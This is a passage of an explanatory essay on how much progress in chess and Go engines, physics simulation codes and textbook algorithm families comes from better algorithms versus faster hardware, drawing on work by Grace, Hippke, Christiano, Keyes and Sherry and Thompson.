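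## Chess and Go: old engines on new computers and new engines on old ones

Chess is easier to test than factoring because a chess program, or *engine*, can play with any amount of computation. Cutting a modern engine's time per move to a thousandth has roughly the same effect as running it on a computer a thousand times slower, so researchers can imitate an old computer without needing one.

In the version of the Elo scale that Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

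1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 percent.

### How an engine chooses a move

The *evaluation* gives each position a score. Traditionally it adds up the values of the pieces (1 for a pawn, a little over 3 for a knight or bishop, about 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) and adjusts for factors such as the safety of the king. The *search* looks ahead through moves and replies, and the engine picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well.

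A typical position offers about 35 moves, so looking at every move and every reply means scoring 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. *Pruning* skips most of them. Suppose move A leaves the engine a pawn ahead after the best reply. The engine then looks at move B and finds that the first reply it checks wins a knight for the opponent. B is already worse than A, so the engine can skip the other 34 replies. If the engine happens to try the best moves first, this method, *alpha-beta*, needs only 69 positions instead of 1,225 and still finds the same move. In a deeper search, each further level multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35.

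Engines also store positions they have already searched, and they look less deeply at moves that seem unpromising. The second shortcut can miss a good move, but Regan lists it among the ideas behind much of the gain from software.

If each extra level of search takes six times as much work, a computer that is six times faster can search one level deeper in the same time. In the 1970s Ken Thompson measured how much an extra level improved play by having versions of his engine Belle play each other. Grace reports that he found a gain of about 200 Elo points per level for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. A gain of 200 points from a sixfold increase in speed is about 77 points per doubling.

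### Fifty points a year

Grace found that the best chess engines gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. In her steadiest record, from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, the top-rated engines improved at that rate between 1985 and 2007. She credits hardware with about half the progress but calls the estimates "very noisy".

The uncertainty comes mostly from how many points each doubling of computer speed added. If speed doubled every two years and each doubling added 60 points, hardware supplied 30 of the 50 points gained each year, or 60 percent. At 30 points per doubling, it supplied 30 percent. Grace's sources contain values across this whole range.

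Her data make it unlikely that better software added almost nothing to the best engines' strength between 1978 and 1989. David Levy and Monty Newborn had implied this by arguing that the engines gained 200 points in those years for each level of search that faster hardware added. But on equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, so software can improve a lot in a few years.

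### The Swedish list in 2008

From 2007 to 2012, nearly all the progress on the Swedish rating list came in a single jump at the end of 2008. The association had just moved some of its engines to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. A new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, so either hardware or software could have caused the jump. Two other rating lists recorded large jumps at around that time without changing their hardware, so software must explain part of the Swedish jump.

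The average engine on the Swedish list gained 120 points from the change of computers. The Swedish jump exceeded the jumps on the other lists by roughly the same amount, and Grace concludes that the new hardware and the new engine both produced large gains. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the jump at about four years of normal progress.

Even the 120 points are hard to break down. Grace attributes 30 to 60 points to each doubling of the number of cores and about 30 to the 64-bit system, which leaves 0 to 30 for doubling the processor's speed. The rules of thumb on chess forums, 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors, give a total of about 170.

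The 64-bit gain also comes partly from algorithms. A chessboard has 64 squares, so a 64-bit processor can hold the positions of all the white pawns in a single number and update them in one or two steps. Regan writes that programmers had discussed this representation since the late 1950s, but only 64-bit processors made it clearly the better choice.

### Go

For Go, Grace reached a similar answer from weaker data. Go players measure differences in strength in *stones*, the head start a weaker player needs for an even game, and programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was sometimes uneven. In a challenge against strong young players, the head start a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but didn't change during another three-year period. Doubling the computation gave Go programs about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range,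 enough for a program to win about 65 percent of games against a copy of itself running at half the speed, and each further doubling added less. If a stone is worth about 100 points and speed doubled every two years, hardware would account for half of the progress. But many of the ratings came from a server where programmers could use any computer they liked, and they tended to bring better ones to important competitions.

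### Stockfish on a 486

Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. A *hardware overhang* exists when computers are fast enough for a task but the algorithms are not yet good enough.

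Hippke used Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016. He limited how many positions it could examine, ran 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines, and converted the limits into computer speeds. Stockfish dropped to 2,850 Elo, about Kasparov's rating, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, executes about 70 million. Hippke estimated the gap between old and new engines at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

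He repeated the analysis in July 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time using the speed of Stockfish itself on old computers. These are some of his results for Stockfish 8:

| Positions per move | Elo | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 335 |
| 17,100 | 2,439 | 201 |
| 34,100 | 2,716 | 277 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 86 |
| 136,500 | 2,977 | 175 |
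| 1,092,300 | 3,205 | 108 |
| 17,476,400 | 3,302 | 14 |

The numbers are uneven, but a doubling clearly adds far more points to a slow engine than to a fast one. This contradicts Grace's statement that each doubling adds the same number of points, and the popular figure of 70 points holds only somewhere in the middle of the range. The speed at which the gains shrink also depends on the engine. In a similar 2013 test of Houdini 3, they fell below 70 points only above 4 million positions per move, compared with around 1 million for Stockfish 8.

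The new analysis moved the year Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997, still about ten years before ordinary PC engines reached it. That date depends heavily on the time allowed per move. According to the table, Stockfish must examine about 83,000 positions per move to play at 2,850 points. It examined 6,200 positions per second on a Pentium from 1995 and 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999, so a typical machine from 1997 would need about three seconds. Kasparov and Deep Blue had about three minutes per move. With that much time, even a 386 from 1989, at 1,000 positions per second, would examine 180,000 positions, more than twice as many as needed. Hippke also warns that his match between speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few for the older machines.

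An independent judgment fits Hippke's table fairly well. In the forum thread *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival engine Komodo, estimated in 2020 that Stockfish 11 with 15 milliseconds per move would give strong grandmasters a fair fight if they had 15 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds per move. If Kaufman's computer examined 1.5 million positions per second, Stockfish had time for about 22,000 per move. That corresponds to about 2,550 points in the table, slightly above the 2,500 required for the grandmaster title. Kaufman had tested Stockfish at this speed only against Komodo, not against people.

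### Adaptation to bigger computers

A new engine may be better because its ideas are better at any speed, or because its developers built it for faster machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wanted to separate these two effects. He hoped to learn how quickly software might improve if research effort grew enormously, and he could learn little about that from gains that come from adapting to faster computers.

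He proposed measuring the algorithmic gain at two levels of play:

- Run the old engine on a computer of its own time, and find how much less computation the new engine needs to equal it.
- Run the new engine on a modern computer, and find how much more computation the old engine needs to equal it.

In his invented example, the new engine can match the old one with 1 percent of the computation, a gain of 100. On the modern machine, however, the old engine would need 10,000 times as much computation as the new one to match it. The extra factor of 100 is the interaction between engine and computer. If the two gains were equal, adaptation would have contributed nothing.

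Christiano offered at least $1,000 for any plausible version of this experiment and $10,000 for a clean and convincing one. When a reader pointed him to Hippke's 2020 test, he said he would probably pay $1,000 for it. The test mainly lacked the other half of the experiment, running an old engine on new hardware.

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, supplied part of that. He first compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to equal Stockfish 13. When Hippke instead slowed Stockfish 13 until it only equaled Stockfish 3, the ratio was a little under 30. The two ratios nearly agree, so there is little sign of adaptation over these eight years. But the second ratio is based on ten games, and by Hippke's standard a useful estimate needs at least 100.

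A good desktop processor became about 8 times faster over the same period. On a log scale, algorithms therefore account for log 32 / log (8 × 32), or about 63 percent, of the progress. Hippke divided up the Elo points instead. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times as much computation. That is half of the 379 points between the two versions on a public rating list, but 30 percent of the 631 points between them in the Stockfish team's own tests. From these figures, he credits algorithms with 50 to 70 percent.

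### Rebel against Stockfish

To cover a longer period, Hippke needed an engine from the 1990s. He and Christiano had both favored Fritz, but versions from before 2001 could not communicate with modern testing software, so he chose Rebel 6. It lost all of its first 1,000 games against Stockfish 14, then the newest version. A rating gap can't be calculated from losses alone, so Hippke rented a server and played another 1,911 games, this time against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it 941 rating points behind, give or take 63.

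| Engine and machine | Elo |
|---|---|
| Rebel 6 on a 1994 Pentium | 2,415 |
| Rebel 6 on a modern computer | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 13 on a modern computer | 3,630 |

With about 200 times as much computation, Rebel gained 274 of the 1,215 points between the first row and the last. Hippke therefore attributes 23 percent of the progress to hardware and 77 percent to algorithms. Because he changed the machine first and the engine second, the algorithms' share includes the whole interaction between hardware and algorithms.

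The split between hardware and algorithms is much closer to even when measured in computation instead of Elo points. Rebel needed 16 million positions per move to play as well as Stockfish 13 did with 20,000, a ratio of 800. Hardware improved by a factor of 200, so on a log scale algorithms account for log 800 / log 160,000, or 56 percent, of the combined gain. Rebel needed nearly eight doublings in hardware speed to gain its 274 points, so dividing up the points understates the importance of hardware. Hippke also warned against quoting a single percentage, because hardware's share of the Elo gain falls from about half over 10 years to less than a quarter over 25.

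These games show how much more computation Rebel needs at a modern level of play. Christiano also asked how little computation a new engine needs to match Rebel on its own Pentium, and Hippke's table for Stockfish 8 allows a rough guess. Stockfish 8 reached 2,439 points with about 17,000 positions per move, while Rebel reached 2,415 with about 90,000, so the gain is only a factor of about 5. The two ratings come from different lists, and games between versions of the same engine probably exaggerate how fast it weakens with less computation. The true gain may therefore be several times larger, but it would have to be 150 times larger to match the factor of 800.

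So most of the algorithmic gain since the mid-1990s seems to appear only with more computation than a home computer of that time could supply. Some of this is adaptation in Christiano's sense. Hippke notes that a modern engine can search many millions of positions per move in tournament games, that developers run most of their tests at a few million, and that probably nobody tunes an engine for fewer. The rest may be because Rebel made poor use of extra speed. The games are not enough to separate these explanations, and nobody in the discussion ran the full experiment that Christiano had described.

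### Memory, books, time and ratings

Christiano wanted the engines in the old half of the test to have only as much memory as a computer of the period had. Hippke gave both Rebel and Stockfish 128 megabytes, which a machine of the 486 era could have had but rarely did. One reader suspected that much of modern engines' lead comes from storing far more positions. Hippke answered that changing the memory shifts Stockfish's strength by only a few points. That is probably true for the sizes people use today, but a test with the few megabytes of a typical 486 would be more convincing.

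People still disagree about whether software that needs more memory counts as software progress. In *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion from October 2025, one participant argued that any real improvement should fit into the 64 kilobytes of an early chess computer. Another replied that, by this logic, programmers in the 1980s had an unfair advantage over Alan Turing in 1948, and software had never improved. They also mentioned that a 2020 version of Stockfish had decisively beaten Fruit 2.1, an engine from 2005, using a thousandth of Fruit's thinking time. If progress were steady, a 1,000-fold gain over fifteen years would mean a gain of about 40-fold over eight, close to the factor of 32 that Hippke measured.

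Engines can also use *opening books*, which list good first moves, and *endgame tables*, which contain perfect play for positions with few pieces. Christiano preferred to leave both out because large computers had produced much of their content, and counting it as better software could greatly overstate the contribution of human research. Hippke switched both off. He estimates that the largest endgame tables, which fill 140 terabytes, add about 50 points, and that opening books matter little.

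The lack of longer games is a more serious gap. The games between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke strongly assumed that longer games would give the same result, but he didn't have time to play them.

Ratings can drift. Early in 2012, the top engines on one list all lost about 200 points at once, which Grace attributes to a change of method. Games between versions of Stockfish give a gap of 631 points, while a list with many different engines gives 379 for the same gap. Christiano's design mostly avoids this problem because two engines are equally strong when each scores half the points, whatever the rating scale.

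The comparison with Kasparov has no such safeguard. One reader asked whether a rating of 2,800 in the 1990s meant the same as 2,800 today. Hippke replied that the ratings of the top 100 human players had risen from about 2,600 in 1970 to 2,700, but that the players may simply have become better as more strong players took up the game.

A bigger worry is that engines and humans mostly play in separate rating pools. In the 2020 forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, mwyoung reported that Sargon, a 1978 home-computer program, was rated only 1,254 on a modern list. Kaufman pointed out that people had estimated its rating at about 1,200 in 1978, on a vastly slower computer. He thought that human ratings are compressed compared with engine ratings, so that 1,275 points for an engine might mean 1,500 or 1,600 for a person, but he still felt that something was "very wrong". If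 the scales disagree this much at the bottom, they may also disagree near 2,850, and the estimate of when Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level could shift by years. The ratios of 32 and 800 don't depend on human ratings.

### Neural evaluation

Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has by default used a small neural network to evaluate positions. Developers train the network in advance on a huge number of positions, so some of the computation behind a good move takes place before the game begins.

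Hippke's ratios count only the computation during play. Unlike Stockfish 3 and Rebel, Stockfish 13 has a neural evaluation, so the gains of 32 and 800 include the benefit of training but not the computation it required. Christiano had meant to avoid this by using a version of Stockfish from before the switch to neural evaluation. The results for Stockfish 8 are less affected by this problem, but Regan notes that developers already relied on massive testing to set the weights in older evaluations.

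How much the computation used in training matters depends on who has to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a network takes 10¹⁹ operations and saves 10⁹ operations on every move. The savings would equal the training computation after 10 billion moves, which the users of a popular engine might play fairly quickly. But a single PC from the 1990s, at 10⁸ operations per second, would have needed about 3,000 years to train the network. For a user today the network is an algorithmic gain, but a developer in the 1990s could not have trained it without better hardware. The same choice of what to count affects regressions in which computing power explains most chess progress, as well as estimates of the returns to research effort in Stockfish.

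Neural engines are also harder to run on old computers. According to one of Christiano's readers, Stockfish's network needs more memory than a PC had in 1997. Another asked how much strength Stockfish would lose on processors that lack instructions for handling several numbers at once. Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network, runs best on graphics processors. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Leela would play at about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, a level that Stockfish 8 reaches with half the computation.

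In the hobbyist test *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1* (November 2025), the old engine had two hours for a game and the new one had one minute, but the old engine still lost. A single game is weak evidence, and part of the new engine's advantage again comes from its training.

The effect is even larger in Go. Another of Christiano's readers pointed out that KataGo, a neural Go program, holds a rank of 5 dan (a strong amateur level) on an online server while running on one processor core and simulating a single line of play per move. Older programs can't reach that rank even on large clusters. The reader attributed most of this gain to hardware, since the search methods are old and training such networks became practical only on recent machines. In a time-leap test, nearly all of the gain would count as algorithmic, because the test starts after training has finished.

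## Physics simulation: fusion codes, equation solvers and spin models

Neural chess engines do part of their computing before the game starts. In physics, a programmer can save computation in another way, by changing the equations that the program solves, which makes it harder to define an algorithmic gain.

Most claims about algorithmic progress in simulation go back to one report on a workshop in June 2003. The mathematician David Keyes, who led the effort, recalls in *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003) that the organizers asked scientists what they would do with a hundred or a thousand times their computing power. The two resulting volumes, *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003) and the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation Volume 2* (2004), call for major new investment in computers and algorithms.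 Grace suspects that the authors chose examples that show progress.

### Effective speed in fusion codes

A chart in the second volume shows increases in the "effective speed" of simulations of magnetic fusion, which uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into nuclei and electrons. The caption attributes the increases to faster hardware and improved algorithms. Grace reads the chart's straight line as the hardware trend and the other lines as gains in several applications. On that reading, hardware and everything else contributed about equally.

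The chapter doesn't define effective speed. Presumably it is how fast a computer would have to run the old algorithm to get the same result in the same time. If a computer sustains 10 billion operations per second and a new algorithm needs a hundredth as many operations, the effective speed is 1,000 billion operations per second.

That definition works only if the two results are equivalent, and the chapter gives no test problem or accuracy to judge this by. The lines also may not describe comparable programs. *Towards Comprehensive Simulation of Fusion Plasmas* (Jardin, 2005) lists four kinds of fusion code, for heating, turbulence, large instabilities and the evolution of the whole plasma. Together they cover timescales from less than a billionth of a second to hours.

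Turbulence codes show why equivalence matters. A charged particle spirals around a magnetic field line, and a full description needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. These codes average over the angle of the spiral, which leaves five numbers. With 100 grid points for each, the grid shrinks from 10¹² points to 10¹⁰. The approximation may be excellent, but the hundredfold saving comes from solving simpler equations.

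*Missing Mathematics for Extreme-scale CFD* (Keyes, 2012) reproduces a similar chart for combustion from the report, with "Low Mach" labelled among the algorithmic advances. Low-Mach models leave out sound waves, so the program can take longer time steps. They work well for slow flames but poorly for explosions.

Changes to the model can also hide progress. *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (Jardin, 2003) distinguishes more complete models from more efficient ones. Most turbulence codes of the time treated electrons crudely, and Jardin estimated that resolving them properly would take 50 to 100 times as much computing. A code that did so would look slower even if its predictions were much better.

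### A forecast of nine orders of magnitude

Keyes and Jardin later made a more explicit split, though it was a forecast. In 2006 Keyes estimated that simulating a typical experiment in ITER, a large fusion reactor planned for southern France, would take 10²⁴ operations with the most common algorithms. The fastest supercomputer of the day, at 280.6 trillion operations per second, would have needed about 113 years. Sipics (2006), in *Taking on the ITER Challenge, Scientists Look to Innovative Algorithms, Petascale Computers*, gives the expected gains over the next decade:

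| Source of the gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| More processors working in parallel | 1.5 |
| Faster and more efficient processors | 1.5 |
| Adaptive grids | 4 |
| Higher-order elements | 1 |
| Coordinates that follow the magnetic field | 1 |
| Implicit time steps | 3 |

Keyes summed this up as "hardware 3, software 9", which gives algorithms a log share of 75 percent.

**Adaptive grids** concentrate points where the plasma changes sharply, which may be as little as 1 percent of the volume. **Higher-order elements** use more complex formulas between points. In Keyes's example, a fourth-order method reaches an error of about one in ten thousand with 10 points in each direction, while a second-order method needs 100. **Coordinates that follow the field** save points because the plasma changes more slowly along the field than across it. All three can solve the same equations to the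 same accuracy with less work, so they are algorithmic gains in the strict sense.

**Implicit time steps** are a less clear case. An explicit program calculates the next state directly from the present one, but its errors grow uncontrollably if the step is too long for the fastest wave. In ITER, such waves can be a million times faster than the events of interest. An implicit program solves a system of equations at each step and remains stable with much longer steps. If each step takes a thousand times as much work but the program needs a million times fewer steps, the total work falls by a factor of 1,000. But the program no longer follows the fastest waves accurately, so a physicist has to judge whether they matter.

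The choice of starting point also makes the software gains look larger. Jardin's *Review of Implicit Methods for the Magnetohydrodynamic Description of Magnetically Confined Plasmas* traces the implicit methods in fusion codes back to the 1960s and 1970s. Three of the nine orders of magnitude therefore come from applying an old idea more widely, much as CPLEX 6.5 gained from decades-old theory.

### The Poisson equation

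The first volume's main example is easier to check because the equation is fixed. The *Poisson equation* gives the electric potential that a set of charges produces. On a grid of *n* × *n* × *n* cells, the potential in each cell equals the average of the potentials in the six neighboring cells plus a term for any charge in the cell. With *n* = 64, there are 262,144 equations and as many unknowns.

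**Banded Gaussian elimination** removes the unknowns one at a time. If the program numbers the cells layer by layer, a cell's neighbor in the next layer is *n*² places later in the list. Removing one unknown creates links among the cells within that distance, so the program updates about *n*² × *n*² coefficients. Doing this for *n*³ unknowns takes about *n*⁷ operations.

**Gauss-Seidel** starts from a guess and sweeps through the grid, resetting each cell to the value its neighbors imply. One sweep takes about *n*³ operations. Jagged errors disappear quickly, but smooth errors that stretch across the grid spread out like heat and take about *n*² sweeps to remove, so the total is about *n*⁵ operations.

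**Successive over-relaxation** (SOR) deliberately overshoots each correction. With the right amount of overshoot, it needs only about *n* sweeps, or *n*⁴ operations. The **conjugate gradient** method, which chooses each correction so that it doesn't undo earlier ones, also takes about *n* steps in its basic form.

**Multigrid** uses a few sweeps to remove the jagged errors and then moves to a grid with half as many cells in each direction. On the coarser grid, the remaining errors look more jagged, so a few sweeps are again enough. The program repeats this on ever coarser grids and carries the corrections back to the finer ones. Each grid has an eighth as many cells as the one before, and 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … adds up to 8/7, so the total work grows as *n*³.

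| Method | Growth | Value for *n* = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Banded Gaussian elimination | *n*⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| Gauss-Seidel | *n*⁵ | 1.07 billion |
| SOR, basic conjugate gradients | *n*⁴ | 16.8 million |
| Multigrid | *n*³ | 262,144 |

The first method takes *n*⁴ = 64⁴ times as many operations as the last, a factor of about 16.8 million. Keyes points out that this equals 24 doublings, which would take 36 years under Moore's law at one doubling every 18 months. By this count, algorithms and hardware each cut a six-month computation to about one second.

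### Where the 17 million comes from

The equality between hardware and algorithmic gains depends on the dates used. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine analyzed elimination for electronic computers in 1947, and 36 years from then is 1983. Multigrid was well established by that point, since Achi Brandt had published an influential version in 1977. But Radii Fedorenko had described the idea in 1961, when only about nine of the 24 hardware doublings would have taken place. Moore's law is also a poor measure of the earliest hardware, because chips didn't exist in 1947.

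A bigger problem is that most of the algorithmic gain was available almost at once. Gauss-Seidel dates from the nineteenth century and accounts for a factor of 4,096, half of the gain on a log scale. David Young analyzed SOR in 1950, which leaves a factor of only 64 for multigrid. At the same assumed rate, hardware doubled 22 times between 1950 and 1983, so algorithms contributed 21 percent of the progress over those years on a log scale. SOR also needs extra sweeps to reach high accuracy. If these multiplied its work by six, algorithms' share would rise to 28 percent, still far below half. Keyes told Sipics that whatever the field and starting year, "I bet someone can make the case" that algorithms had outpaced Moore's law, but that case would be hard to make for Poisson solvers on a fixed grid starting in 1950.

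The powers of *n* also leave out constant factors. If multigrid needed 50 operations for every one that the formula counts, and elimination needed one, the gain would be about 340,000. The advantage also grows with the grid, in line with Cook's objection to the LP speedup. Ignoring constant factors, it rises from about 65,000 for *n* = 16 to more than 4 billion for *n* = 256.

Early users could not have solved the larger problem. Elimination on a grid with 64 cells per side has to store about *n*⁵ numbers, or roughly a billion. According to slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), the CDC 7600, a 1970s supercomputer, had room for about 65,000 in its primary memory, which is too few for even one value per cell.

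Keyes says that running the best algorithm on the best hardware yields "two factors of 16 million each". This assumes that the two gains are independent, but modern machines tend to run elimination more efficiently than multigrid. They do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data, and multigrid does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. Fusion codes show how large the difference in efficiency can be. Jardin reports that a heating code built on dense matrices, which involve a lot of arithmetic per number, reached 60 percent of its computer's peak speed. In 2003 Jardin put large plasma codes in general at 2 to 10 percent. If elimination and multigrid differed that much, multigrid's gain in running time would be 6 to 30 times smaller than its gain in operation count.

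The cube-shaped grid is also an ideal case. The U.S. Department of Energy volume describes multigrid and similar methods as more fragile than general-purpose solvers, and says they could still fail or run slowly on problems with uneven materials or strong directional effects. The first volume adds that some of the historical gain came from redesigning the *discretization*, the step that turns a continuous equation into a finite system of equations. Counting that gain is legitimate if the new discretization is as accurate as the old one, but the record then includes more than faster ways to solve the same finite system.

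### Seven orders of magnitude in spin models

The claim most favorable to algorithms concerns spin models, which are used to simulate magnets. The nanoscience chapter in the U.S. Department of Energy volume credits the physicist David Landau with pointing out the importance of algorithms in materials simulation. Between 1970 and 1995, according to the chapter, faster computers sped up spin-model simulations by three orders of magnitude, and better theory and algorithms added another seven. On a log scale, theory and algorithms would account for 70 percent of the total speedup.

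The simplest spin model, the *Ising model*, is a grid of tiny magnets, called spins, that point up or down. Neighbors that point the same way have less energy, while heat makes spins flip at random. A *Monte Carlo* simulation generates a long series of random arrangements, each appearing as often as physics predicts at a given temperature, and averages over them. The traditional method tries one spin at a time, flipping it with a probability that is lower if the flip would raise the energy.

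This works well at most temperatures. Near the phase transition, where the grid is about to become magnetized, aligned regions of every size appear. Flipping single spins mostly changes the edges of these regions, so a region can take a very long time to disappear. On a two-dimensional grid with *L* spins per side, the number of sweeps needed for a fresh arrangement grows slightly faster than *L*². Physicists call this *critical slowing down*. Gauss-Seidel has a similar problem, because changes pass from neighbor to neighbor and take about *n*² sweeps to affect the whole grid.

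Cluster updates, which Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang introduced in 1987, flip whole regions. Ulli Wolff's 1989 version works like this:

1. Pick a spin at random.
2. Add each neighbor that points the same way with probability 1 − exp(−2*J*/*kT*), where *J* is the strength of the coupling between neighbors, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant.
3. Do the same for the neighbors of every spin added, until the cluster stops growing.
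4. Flip the whole cluster.

At the transition in two dimensions, the probability in step 2 is about 59 percent. This formula sizes the clusters so that the simulation can flip every one of them and still produce arrangements with the correct frequencies. Since a single update can reverse a region that spans the grid, the number of sweeps hardly grows with *L*.

The gain is therefore roughly *L*^1.9, which is several thousand for *L* = 100 and about half a million for *L* = 1,000. Cluster updates alone would give a gain of seven orders of magnitude only on a grid with about 5,000 spins per side. The chapter gives neither a grid size nor a breakdown, but other methods probably contributed, such as *histogram reweighting*, which uses a simulation at one temperature to calculate results at nearby temperatures. Cluster updates gain little far from the transition because single flips already work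 well there.

The claim's estimate of hardware gains looks too low. Three orders of magnitude in 25 years is one doubling every two and a half years, slower than either usual version of Moore's law. The CDC 7600 had a peak speed of 36 million operations per second. Winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for the fastest scientific applications, reached 1 billion in 1988 and, according to Keyes, 1,020 billion in 1998. If growth was steady between those years, the 1995 speed would be about 130 billion, some 3,600 times that of the CDC 7600, and algorithms' share would be 66 percent. If hardware speed had instead doubled every 18 months, it would have grown by five orders of magnitude, and algorithms' share would be 58 percent.

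So algorithmic gains still exceed hardware gains for large grids near the transition, even with a more generous estimate for hardware. This is also the cleanest physics example in one respect, because cluster updates simulate exactly the same model as single-spin updates and can reach the same statistical accuracy. However, the prize-winning machines owed much of their speed to parallel processors. Single-spin updates are easy to divide among processors because each spin depends only on its neighbors, but a cluster can stretch across all the processors. Single-spin updates may therefore have gained more from these machines than cluster updates did.

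### Exascale machines

Parallel processing also makes Moore's law a poor measure of hardware progress in later decades. From 1988 to 2003, the speed of the prize-winning applications rose 35,000-fold, while ten doublings of chip density would account for only about a 1,000-fold rise. Some of the extra speed came from bigger budgets. Keyes reports that the winning speed rose 1.35 million-fold between 1988 and 2008, while the cost of a given speed fell by a factor of about 310,000 between 1989 and 2009.

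In 2012 he warned that *exascale* computers, which perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, would be harder to program than earlier generations. Clock speeds had stopped rising, so gains would have to come from many more cores, and memory was lagging behind. Fetching a number from main memory already took about a thousand times as long as an arithmetic operation, and he expected that ratio to grow tenfold. Methods that minimize arithmetic might then be poorly suited to the hardware, and programmers might do better to repeat calculations than to move data.

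The US Exascale Computing Project, which ended in 2024, set a group of its applications the goal of running 50 times as fast as they had on machines of around 20 petaflops (20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second). This goal measures only the total speedup. Dividing the speedup between hardware and algorithms presents the same problem as with GPU solvers for linear programs, because code written for ordinary processors can't use the GPUs that supply most of an exascale machine's speed.

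## Are the showcase domains typical? A survey of 113 algorithm families

Linear programming, SAT solving and chess became standard examples of algorithmic progress because their programs had improved so much. People would be less likely to write reports about problems whose best algorithms hadn't changed in decades. An average taken only from successful fields will overstate progress in algorithms generally, however carefully researchers measure each field. The PCAST statement is an extreme case, since its only worked example was one linear program.

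Grace discussed this problem in 2013. She had looked for areas where progress was easy to measure, and she noted that mixed-integer programming drew attention only after its solvers had become fast. She thought readers should treat many such estimates as optimistic rather than representative, and Hernandez and Brown repeat this caveat.

Grace trusts planned competitions more than retrospectives, and problems singled out early more than problems chosen after they had become easier. Her SAT data support this, since the problems Marques-Silva chose afterwards show much faster progress than the competition problems.

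Even planned competitions measure only some qualities, and Grace expects easily measured qualities to improve faster than vague ones. For example, it is easier to test how well a program recognizes speech in one setting than the range of settings in which it works, though users may care more about the range. She still thinks an optimistic sample is a good guide to how fast progress can be, as long as people don't treat it as the average.

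### A sample drawn from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) chose its sample without considering how much the algorithms had improved. They compared the courses at 20 leading computer science departments and picked the eleven subjects that overlapped most, from combinatorics to bioinformatics. For each subject they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed. From these 57 textbooks they identified 113 *algorithm families*, each containing all the algorithms that solve one problem. Comparison sorting, for example, has 18. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements.

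A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the growth of the number of steps in the worst case, for example from *n*² to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the size of the problem. It must also give exact answers. Sherry and Thompson leave out approximate and quantum algorithms, and they give no credit for spreading the same work over more processors or for using less memory. The average family has eight algorithms, but only 1.44 improvements on the first one. The two formulas are:

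gain = steps of the old algorithm at size *n* / steps of the new algorithm at size *n*

yearly improvement = gain^(1/*t*) − 1

Here *t* is the number of years, starting no earlier than 1940. For their hardware comparison, Sherry and Thompson use SPECInt, a standard benchmark of processor speed, from 1978 to 2017. An earlier draft of their study, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at a factor of 50,000, or about 32 percent a year over 39 years.

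### Why the size of the problem matters

One of the families is nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item closest to a given one. The obvious method checks all *n* items. If the items are numbers, a program can sort them in advance, compare the given number with the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. Each search then takes about log₂ *n* steps. Tree structures extend the idea to points on a map.

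| Items | Checking every item | Halving the range | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 33 million |

With a million items, the algorithmic gain from binary search equals the hardware gain of 50,000. The hardware gain is much larger with a thousand items, while the algorithmic gain is larger with a billion. But binary search needs a sorted list, so it saves time only for someone who searches the same items many times.

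### Half improved very little

Just under half of the families hardly improved at any problem size, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Those 14 percent went from exponential time, where each additional item multiplies the work, to polynomial time, where the work grows as a fixed power of *n*. For instance, building the best search tree for a set of items once took exponential time, but two papers in 1971 brought it down to *n*³ and then to *n* log *n*.

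| Problem size | Families that beat hardware | Median improvement per year | Algorithms' log share in the median family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 33% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 47% |

The last column assumes that hardware improved by 32 percent a year. On these numbers, the median family gained more from hardware than from algorithms at all three sizes. According to Sherry and Thompson, its gains from algorithms overtake those from hardware only at a size of 1.06 trillion.

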